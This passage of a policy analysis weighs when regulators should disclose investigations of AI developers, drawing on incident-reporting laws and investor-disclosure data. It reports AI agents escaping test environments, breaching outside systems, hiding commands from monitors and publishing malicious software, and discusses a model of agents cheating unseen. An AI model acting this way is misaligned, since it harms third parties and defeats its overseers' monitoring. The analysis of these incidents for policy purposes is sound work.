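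Reports differ on when the investigation began. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says it began in the summer, and Capelouto and Gold say only that it began earlier in the year. Walker writes that it began before OpenAI's disclosure of July 21. If so, the FTC had been investigating for at least ten weeks when the news broke, and the Hugging Face incident cannot have prompted the probe. Almost every report still presented the incident as background to the probe. The FTC had confirmed that it was investigating without saying why, and reporters turned to the most obvious explanation.

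The confirmation came one day after AI executives signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. Ferguson had also recently accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He may be right, but a regulator who comments on companies' motives while investigating them makes it harder for the public to see the investigation as neutral.

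The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14 and confirmed them to CBS News the next morning, after Curi reported them. Each was more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The last two fall under the FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. A company that advertises a model as safe while its own staff know otherwise may have deceived its customers, regardless of what the law requires on testing.

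Capelouto and Gold's September headline also named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, next to the two developers. Two weeks later, Curi's source said that "third party AI organizations" would receive demands at a later date, which suggests that the FTC may want METR's evidence and does not necessarily suspect it of anything. Readers of the headline could not have known this. A large developer can withstand that kind of confusion more easily than a small nonprofit whose work depends on its reputation for independence.

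OpenAI had been through a similar episode in July 2023, when the Washington Post published an FTC demand to the company. The demand was about 20 pages long and included questions on data security and on false statements ChatGPT had made about people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the request had started with a leak. The FTC does not appear to have announced an outcome, so more than three years later outsiders cannot tell whether that case is still open, has ended, or has become part of the new one.

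### How the five cases compare

| Investigation | Step that became public | When the public learned | Who broke the news | Did officials name the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 states: OpenAI | Subpoena of June 12 | Within about a day | Wall Street Journal | No. OpenAI confirmed it |
| Alabama: OpenAI | Subpoena of August 24 | Same day | Attorney general | Yes, and published the subpoena |
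| EU AI Office: OpenAI and Anthropic, by press accounts | Requests of August 24 | Same week; names by October 9 | Commissioner; news media for the names | No |
| California: OpenAI | Opening, in September, then the subpoena | In September | Attorney general | Yes |
| FTC: OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Preparation of demands | September 30, by one account ten weeks or more after the opening | New York Post | Yes, after the leak |

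In all five cases the news came out before any finding, and no authority applied a published test. All five investigations stayed secret for far less time than a typical SEC investigation. This is partly because nobody can list the investigations of AI developers that are still secret, and partly because many people were watching. Two of the investigations leaked before or when an information demand went out, although AI companies have the same right to confidentiality as the SEC's targets.

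Reports of scrutiny then contributed to more enforcement. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of which the companies had never disclosed. Two days later, Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June over harm to users, cited the report in asking a court for a temporary injunction against the company. The next day, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the July breach. A company that expects reports about its internal reviews to be used against it in court will be more careful about what it writes down during them.

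### What incident-reporting laws keep confidential

Regulators can also learn of problems from incident reports, in which developers notify an authority that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same words.

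The definition is narrow. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the fourth, a developer must report when a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

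Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the July incident. The requirement of greater catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it is unclear whether they hid what they were doing or simply used every means available to finish their task. The exception for deliberate tests probably does not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

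Because an incident must meet every condition, doubts about each one compound. Suppose a developer's lawyers see a 60 percent chance that a court would find deception, an 80 percent chance that it would find no deliberate test, and a 25 percent chance that it would find a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If these judgments are independent, the chance that the law requires a report is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 12 percent. The lawyers would also have to make these judgments early, when they know least about what happened. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information, so a law should not make it a condition of reporting.

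When a developer reports a safety incident in California, the public sees almost nothing. The developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot get them through a records request. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names. New York gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office inside the state's financial regulator.

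Confidentiality probably does more than the penalties to make developers report. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a firm has a 10 percent chance of being found out and would lose $100 million if the news became public. Concealment would cost it about $10.1 million on average, only $100,000 of which comes from the fine. A confidential report would cost it almost nothing, while a public one would cost $100 million. The firm will report if it trusts the state to keep the report confidential, but if it doesn't, hardly any fine California can impose would persuade it to.

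None of the state laws automatically triggers an investigation when a report arrives. In California, the Office of Emergency Services reviews reports, but only the attorney general can sue. The law lets either of them pass a report to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. An attorney general can therefore open an investigation based on a report that the public will never see, and can still announce the investigation. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws put too many limits on what states may share about companies' assessments of their internal models. They think this information is of little use to a state agency with limited authority, because the federal government would have to handle any real threat to national security.

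In the EU, the AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the rules, so a company's report reaches the people who can fine it. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the office, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The office sent its first requests 34 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The notification may have helped to shape them, although the office had gained its enforcement powers only in early August and also sent questions to other developers. The US aviation scheme separates reporting from enforcement by sending pilots' reports to NASA.

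The AI Act treats these reports as confidential. Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share them with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, so US officials could one day learn from the EU about an incident at an American company. Under separate rules, providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in education or the courts, will report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. The public has no right to see those reports (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). The EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

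People other than the developer can also make reports. The AI Office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on others' models. California lets the public report incidents and protects certain safety employees who take their concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list. Duball describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators. One had been OpenAI's contact for the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. Whatever happened in that case, other employees now have a reason to take their concerns to an official instead of an evaluator, or to keep quiet.

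A government that relies on a company to report an incident may learn of it late, as happened in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Officials could not have warned the public during those three months under any announcement policy, because they did not know about the breach.

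OpenAI said on September 30 that it had notified 100 outside organizations affected by its models' behavior. It sent notices where a model had bypassed someone's security controls, might have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a third party's website or service. OpenAI told each organization what had happened to it and gave the public the total. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all developers must immediately give notice of such incidents and fix them. According to Curi, the announcement followed Anthropic's use of government systems, which the administration called "fraudulent." Congress had passed no law imposing these requirements, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored them.

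### What developers tell investors

OpenAI and Anthropic both moved toward selling shares to the public in 2026, which brings stricter disclosure duties than private companies have. The SEC's rules for offering documents require a company to describe important legal proceedings, including any that it knows a government authority is contemplating. The rules clearly cover a lawsuit from eight states, but they may not cover a first request for documents, because the authority has not yet decided whether to bring a case. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about when an inquiry becomes a case.

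Offering documents are also a slow way to disclose investigations. A company may submit its draft to the SEC confidentially and need not publish it until 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. OpenAI had already filed when the states' subpoena arrived in June, so the filing could not have mentioned it, and potential investors learned of the investigation from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The FTC had confirmed its demand to the company 11 days earlier, so the filing could add details such as the possible cost but could not be the first disclosure.

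The best evidence on what AI companies tell investors about harm comes from a November 2026 study by Allmendinger and colleagues. They collected 9,001 incidents in which an AI system caused harm from three public databases covering 2016 to September 2026. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems. They sorted both the incidents and the risks described in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the incident and could check whether the company had warned of that type of risk.

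| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and after it | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies rarely changed their disclosures after an incident. In 1,049 cases the company had not mentioned that type of risk before, and it mentioned it in its next filing in only 99 of them, or 9 percent. Companies rewrote a warning to refer to what had happened after about 1 percent of all incidents. They reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves.

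Company filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, where an AI system makes errors or someone attacks it, but in only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to elections. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not mention that kind of harm in its filings before or afterward. Much of the gap results from US rules, under which harm to outsiders is not material to investors if it never costs the company money.

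Two AI models from Anthropic sorted the incidents. A person independently labeled 100 of them, and agreement with the main model scored 0.92 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The choice of 24 risk types matters more than the use of AI models for sorting. With the risks grouped into seven broad domains, 42 percent of incidents would still fall outside anything the company had disclosed. If any mention of any AI harm counted as disclosure, the share would be 26 percent.

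The method also gives companies credit easily. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI, such as a warning that its models may make mistakes. A company could write that sentence once and get credit for every later chatbot error. Such warnings have become common. The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025.

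The study mostly covers established companies such as Alphabet and Meta. It provides little direct evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither was filing annual or quarterly reports during the period. It also measures warnings about types of risk, not statements about investigations. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that going public will make AI developers much more open about harm to outsiders. The victims of the July incident were third parties, the group filings serve worst.

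Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could change this by holding companies to account for harm to others. Once a regulator can fine a company for a harm, or a state can sue over it, the harm becomes a cost that investors care about, and the company has to consider disclosing it. An investigation often comes first, but if the company judges it too minor to matter to investors and the regulator says nothing, the harm stays out of the public record.

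## How far the financial evidence applies to AI developers

Researchers have measured the costs of early disclosure to financial firms better than its benefits to anyone else, and none of these studies covers an AI developer. Their figures are still a reasonable starting point. A regulator can put them into a simple rule, see the result, and then ask which figures would differ for an AI developer.

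### A decision rule

Suppose a regulator has just opened an investigation and can either name the company now or say nothing until it has a finding. The choice depends on six quantities. (Some of these letters stood for other things in earlier formulas.)

- p is the chance that the investigation ends in a finding.
- B is the benefit of an early warning if there is a finding.
- h is the harm to the company if there is none.
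- L is the chance that the news leaks anyway.
- d is the deterrence gained because developers expect announcements.
- c is the cooperation lost for the same reason.

Naming the company now is the better choice when

(1 − L) × [p × B − (1 − p) × h] + d − c > 0

The expression in square brackets is the average result of announcing many similar cases. Multiplying by (1 − L) reduces that result, because an announcement changes little if the public would soon have heard anyway. Deterrence and cooperation are outside the brackets because they depend on how all developers behave, not on how this case ends.

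If d and c are small or cancel out, B must exceed h × (1 − p) ÷ p. About 25 percent of the investigations that Solomon and Soltes studied led to enforcement, so p = 0.25 and B must be more than 3 times h. In the British data, 56 percent closed without action, so p = 0.44 and B must be more than about 1.3 times h. A regulator that chooses its cases well therefore needs a much smaller benefit to justify announcing them.

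Leaks reduce the average gain or loss from announcing, but they do not change that threshold. Suppose that h is $100 million, B is $400 million and p is 0.25. Announcing is then worth $25 million on average without leaks, and $5 million if there is an 80 percent chance of a leak. If B were only $200 million, announcing would lose $25 million on average without leaks, and $5 million with the same chance of a leak.

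This changes if the harm from lost cooperation exceeds the benefit of deterrence, say by $10 million per case. Announcing the $400 million warning is then worth $15 million if there is no chance of a leak, but it loses $5 million on average if the chance is 80 percent. The rule probably exaggerates this effect, because a developer that expects its case to leak has less reason to care about the regulator's policy, so d and c should shrink too.

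Investigations of AI developers probably often become public before regulators announce them. In the SEC data that Blackburne and colleagues studied, only 19 percent of companies initially disclosed that they were under investigation, but the press reported several of the 2026 AI probes before officials did. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson answered that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. The Commission had declined to name the companies in October, but it thus confirmed their names before opening a formal investigation.

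A leak is also a poor substitute for an announcement. It can come late, and it can mislead readers, as Capelouto and Gold's headline about METR may have done. An official notice could have explained METR's role. The rule leaves out this benefit of an announcement, which is largest when L is high.

### What to assume about harm and benefit

The best available estimate of h is 11.7 percent, which is how far companies that disclosed an SEC investigation trailed companies that did not disclose theirs, when the SEC charged neither. This is probably an upper limit. Anthropic went public in November at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so each percentage point is worth $15 billion.

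| Assumed harm (h) | Where the percentage comes from | h at $1.5 trillion | B needed if p = 0.25 | B needed if p = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | Five insurers that the FCA named, one day | $5 billion | $15 billion | $6 billion |
| 2% | European dawn raids, about a week | $30 billion | $90 billion | $38 billion |
| 6.7% | Solomon and Soltes's working paper, two months | $101 billion | $302 billion | $128 billion |
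| 11.7% | Solomon and Soltes, one year | $176 billion | $527 billion | $223 billion |

There are good reasons not to apply the bottom row literally to AI developers. Doing so would rule out almost any early announcement about a company this large, since few warnings could be worth half a trillion dollars. But the companies in that study were suspected of financial fraud, so investors doubted the accounts they used to value the companies. An inquiry into whether an AI developer contained its test models raises a narrower doubt. However, much of an AI developer's value lies in profits it hopes to earn years from now, and a regulator's power to delay a model's release may threaten more of those profits than a fine would.

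Market value is also the wrong measure of what society loses. If customers leave Anthropic for a competitor, the competitor gains much of what Anthropic loses. A shareholder who sells at a temporary low loses what the buyer gains. Society loses things like abandoned research and managers' wasted time. If these losses came to a tenth of the 11.7 percent, h would be about $18 billion and B would need to exceed $53 billion at p = 0.25, but nobody knows the right fraction. A regulator may also think it unfair to impose the whole loss on a company that did nothing wrong, even if others gain from it.

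Nobody has measured B for AI. A rough estimate is the number of people or organizations at risk, times the share who would act on a warning, times the loss each would avoid. OpenAI notified 100 outside organizations affected by its models. If an early warning had saved each of them $1 million, B would have been $100 million, less than a hundredth of the amount needed even in the top row at p = 0.25. A one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster would add another $100 million, but no incident record is long enough to show whether that chance is realistic.

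The answer therefore depends mostly on two guesses: how much of a company's market loss to count, and how likely a warning is to prevent something very bad. The financial studies provide a little evidence about how much of the loss to count, but none about how likely a warning is to work.

### Where AI differs from finance

An early warning can be worth more in AI cases than in accounting cases. The false figures in an accounting case are already published when investigators arrive, but a dangerous AI system may keep doing harm until the investigation ends. Suppose a system does $10 million of harm a month and a warning would prevent half of it. The warning would be worth $70 million over the 14 months of NHTSA's Waymo investigation, but $10 million over the roughly two months California took to sue OpenAI. Continuing harm therefore strengthens the case for early disclosure mainly where regulators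 are slow.

More people can also act on news of an investigation. A user can stop relying on a chatbot for medical advice, and a company can limit what an AI agent may do on its network. However, many victims in 2026 were not customers. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) lists incidents from May to September, including one in which a Claude model published a malicious software package during a test and 15 computers installed it. The people running those computers needed to know what the package was and how to remove it, and the developer's name would have helped them very little.

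Even the developer may need the warning. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) notes that OpenAI realized its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. A notice that describes an incident without naming a culprit can therefore help identify the culprit, which seldom happens with a notice about bad financial advice.

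A notice that doesn't name its target gives an AI developer little protection, and less than it gives the FCA's unnamed insurers, because there are so few leading developers. Officials in Brussels named nobody in the autumn, but the press named OpenAI and Anthropic anyway. If two developers have already published incidents of the kind under investigation, most of the suspicion falls on those two, whether or not the regulator is investigating them.

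A regulator's announcement has much less effect, good or bad, when the company has already published the facts. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published for people buying its shares, disclosed the FTC's information demand (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). It also described how four models had escaped their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, took control of another organization's system and viewed a person's personal data. Investors would then have learned little more about these events from even an unusually blunt FTC press release.

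Investors bought the shares anyway, at a price above the range Anthropic had expected. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. Neither comparison shows what the investigation cost, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without it.

A better estimate will take time. Anthropic (2026) expected trading to begin on November 19, so by early December there were about two weeks of share prices, far too few to estimate how the shares normally move with the market. OpenAI had no public share price, only a reported valuation target of $1.25 trillion. At a private company, the cost of an announcement would appear in the terms of its next funding round, which outsiders rarely see.

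Disclosure also benefits investors less when a company is private, since the few large funds that own such companies can ask questions directly. The benefit and the harm both rise around a stock market listing, because members of the public are about to buy for the first time and the company sells many shares at a single price. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares at $83. A price 2 percent lower would have cost it about $1.6 billion, and a price 11.7 percent lower would have cost it about $9.3 billion. A regulator should be particularly sure of its facts in those weeks, but staying silent until the sale is over would be unfair to the buyers.

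AI regulators depend more than financial regulators on what companies tell them, so losing companies' cooperation would do more harm. A bank regulator has routine reports and inspections, and victims of bad advice can complain, but evidence that an AI agent misbehaved during a test is usually on the developer's computers. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their record of incidents is limited by what organizations chose to disclose. The evidence can also be unreliable. Hochberg reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators examined, although OpenAI said none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read.

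Suppose developers report 40 near misses a year, and each report prevents $5 million in harm. If announcing investigations discourages a tenth of the reports, it costs $20 million a year. For a regulator that announces four investigations a year, c would be $5 million per investigation. If half the reports were lost, c would be $25 million. Independent testing can make up for some of the lost reports. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did not need a company's report to find 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. These included using fake identities to get malicious code into a real project.

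Security details have no close equivalent in finance. A notice about unsuitable pensions does not help anyone sell more of them, but a notice explaining how an AI agent escaped containment may help an attacker use the same flaw. That risk is a reason to omit technical details or delay publishing them until the flaw is fixed, but not by itself a reason to withhold the company's name.

The law is also less settled, so a case may close for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic told investors that courts have not decided whether AI systems are products or services, which affects who is liable for the harm they cause. The lawyers Constantin cites doubt that the EU's AI Act covers the summer's incidents, but Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

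This exposes a weakness in the rule, which counts the benefit of a warning only if there is a finding. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a hazard is real and a 40 percent chance that the law covers it. Then p is 24 percent, and B must exceed about 3.2 times h. But users benefit from a warning about any real hazard, whether or not it is legal. If the regulator counts that benefit in all 60 percent of cases, B needs to exceed only about 1.3 times h, even if the regulator counts the harm to every company it does not sanction. Legal uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to withhold a warning. The regulator also has good reason to explain a closure when the law is uncertain, because readers might otherwise take a gap in the law as proof that a product is safe.

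Finally, some of the officials who investigate AI developers have political motives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic's prospectus warns its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The worry is reasonable, even though a company has its own reasons to describe scrutiny as political. If an official opened one groundless investigation for every ordinary one, p would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and B would have to exceed 7h instead of 3h. Keeping investigations secret doesn't solve the problem, since a motivated official can still leak or quietly drop a case against a friend. A published test and a record of closed cases would make both abuses easier to spot.

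### Four situations

Besides naming the company now or waiting for a finding, a regulator can publish a notice that describes the incident without naming the company, or name the company once the evidence reaches a set threshold.

The rule shows when an evidence threshold justifies the delay. Suppose 25 of 100 investigations will end in a finding, and the regulator uses the three-month review from the earlier example. The review removes 60 percent of the 75 cases that would end without a finding and 10 percent of the 25 that would end with one, leaving 30 and about 22 respectively. If the hazard does steady harm during a year-long investigation, waiting three months also loses a quarter of the warning's value. Naming all 100 companies at opening is worth 25B − 75h, while naming only those that remain after the review is worth about 17B − 30h.

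Silence is therefore best if B is less than about 1.8 times h, naming after the review is best if B is between about 1.8 and 5.5 times h, and naming at opening is best if B is higher. The middle range narrows as investigations get shorter. If they last six months, the review uses up half the warning time, and naming after it is best only if B is between about 2.7 and 3.3 times h. At California's speed, a three-month review would outlast the investigation.

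| Situation | Silence | Incident notice, no culprit | Naming at an evidence threshold | Naming at opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident already public | Leaves rumors uncorrected | Adds almost nothing | Later than the public needs | Best choice, if the wording is neutral |
| Hidden, continuing hazard | Leaves users exposed | Helps people who can act without the name | Best choice for moderate harm | Best choice for severe harm |
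| Paperwork inquiry | Best for individual names | Works if it says who received the questions | Only if the replies raise real concerns | Misleads readers |
| Unfixed security flaw | Best in public, with private warnings | Best once there is a fix | Only if it can omit the flaw | Risks helping attackers |

Under each option, the regulator also needs a way to close the investigation. If it has named a company, it should publish a closure notice that names the company again and gives the reason. If it has described only an incident, it should say in the closure notice whether the danger is over and what people should still do. If it has disclosed nothing, a public closure notice would reveal the investigation, so it should instead send the company a letter and publish a yearly count of closed cases.

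Some incidents are already public, as the Hugging Face attack was. Suppose B and h are both $100 million, p is 0.25, and there is a 95 percent chance that the investigation will come out anyway. Naming the company then loses $2.5 million on average, which is trivial compared with the benefit of replacing speculation with a short, accurate statement. The regulator should say what it is investigating and that it has reached no conclusion, roughly as the Commission's spokesperson did in December.

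The main risk of disclosure is that companies will cooperate less. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A regulator can reduce this problem by mentioning that the company disclosed the incident itself, and by asking competitors that volunteered less the same questions. The closure notice matters more here than the opening one, because people will remember the incident long after they have forgotten the investigation. If the case closed because the law did not cover the conduct, the regulator should state that plainly in the notice.

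Suppose investigators suspect that an AI agent sold to businesses is copying customers' files to an outside server, and nobody else has noticed. Customers need the agent's name so they can stop using it immediately. A notice that didn't name the agent would lead some of them to check their own systems, but others would switch off safe products or do nothing. In this case, B could easily be several times h.

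How long a regulator should wait before naming a developer depends on how bad the harm could be. If the files contain routine business data, spending a few weeks checking the evidence would spare some innocent companies, with only modest harm from the delay. If the agent can physically injure people or disable a hospital's systems, the regulator should name the developer at once, even on fairly weak evidence. In either case, it can first ask the developer to suspend the product. If the developer agrees and informs its customers, this provides much of the benefit of an announcement, and the regulator can wait for better evidence.

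The AI Office's requests of August 24, titled "Simple request for information" according to Mätzler, are a good example of a paperwork inquiry. If one recipient in twenty eventually faced a finding, B would have to exceed 19 times h to justify disclosure. A questionnaire about documents rarely points to a danger that users could avoid.

The regulator can still publish the questions and say that every leading developer received them. Smaller companies can then check themselves against the questions, and no recipient looks worse than its competitors. Listing all the recipients would also be fine, but listing only some would make readers wonder why. If the AI Office then asks one company for more, it should judge that request separately, on the evidence it has at that point. When the inquiry ends, the office can publish a short notice of how many companies replied and what it learned.

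OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously undiscovered security flaw. Suppose a flaw like that exposes 1,000 organizations, an attack would cost each of them $2 million, and a fix is a month away. If nobody discloses the flaw, attackers have a 5 percent chance of finding it in that month, so the expected loss is $100 million. A detailed public notice raises the chance to 40 percent but lets half of the organizations protect themselves, so the expected loss is $400 million. The notice would reduce the expected loss only if more than 87.5 percent of the organizations could protect themselves.

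A private warning reduces the expected loss to $60 million if it raises the chance of an attack to only 10 percent and 70 percent of the recipients protect themselves. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar separation for AI safety information. Developers would give commercially sensitive details about their models only to government, but would also share information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. The regulator can publish the incident once a fix is available, and decide separately whether to name the company. If it names the company before then, it should avoid describing the flaw or the affected software, which may be hard in a small industry.

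### The case for routine disclosure

One argument for announcing every AI investigation is that secrecy works badly in this industry. A handful of companies attract enormous press attention, so news of their investigations reaches the public anyway, often late and through people with an interest in the outcome. Routine announcements would give everyone the same information at the same time. They might also reduce stigma. When a regulator names one company a year, people reasonably assume the case is exceptional, but with routine announcements they would learn that many investigations come to nothing.

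AI safety also affects people who have no contract with the developer and no way to ask it questions. Arnold and Llerena come closest to making this argument for AI. They want governments to have the power to pass information to the public and to vulnerable companies, and they think that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, were invaluable in analyzing the Hugging Face breach. The FCA's Therese Chambers made the deterrence argument for financial firms. For decades, NHTSA has published a notice when it opens an investigation, and it still gets manufacturers to recall their products.

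But this evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Arnold and Llerena call for more information about incidents and for clear rules on confidentiality. Outside experts could analyze the July breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI had published what happened. An announcement naming only a company and a subject would have given them much less to analyze. NHTSA investigates cars that owners and crash investigators can inspect themselves, whereas outsiders usually cannot inspect an AI developer's internal tests.

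### The case for routine confidentiality

The best argument for keeping AI investigations confidential is that fear of publicity could lead developers to report fewer near misses, depriving the regulator and the public of warnings about dangers that only developers can see. One announcement might prevent some harm, but a regulator known for making announcements could receive fewer reports for years. This argument is stronger for AI than for finance, because a developer may be the only one that knows one of its models escaped.

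Several researchers want reporting channels that protect companies from some of that exposure. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own, so that reporting brings a benefit as well as a risk. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize their reports. Hochberg thinks developers should give an independent body reports of incidents, the fixes they applied and independent checks of those fixes.

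Hochberg's mathematical model is also relevant. In it, a developer trains an AI agent with a penalty for cheating whenever a monitor catches it. His main result is that the penalty favors hidden cheating over open cheating if hiding reduces the chance of detection by more than the share of the reward lost by hiding. He wrote about AI agents, not companies, but a developer deciding whether to report a fault faces much the same choice. In the model, rewarding honest reports can work where a penalty alone fails. For companies, the equivalent reward would be a lower fine and keeping the report confidential.

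The financial sector's objections to disclosure are weaker for large AI developers. TheCityUK worried about small firms that would not survive losing a few customers, and the House of Lords committee worried about disproportionate harm to firms that are never sanctioned. Both concerns apply fully to a small evaluator such as METR, but less to a developer worth more than a trillion dollars, which can issue its own statement within the hour and have major newspapers print it.

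A regulator can keep reports confidential and still announce the investigations that begin in other ways. But in such a small industry, people may guess that an investigation began with a report, and developers may not trust the regulator to keep their reports separate from the investigations it announces. The most important unknown in the comparison is how many fewer reports developers would make, which a regulator could find out by counting reports before and after it starts to announce investigations.
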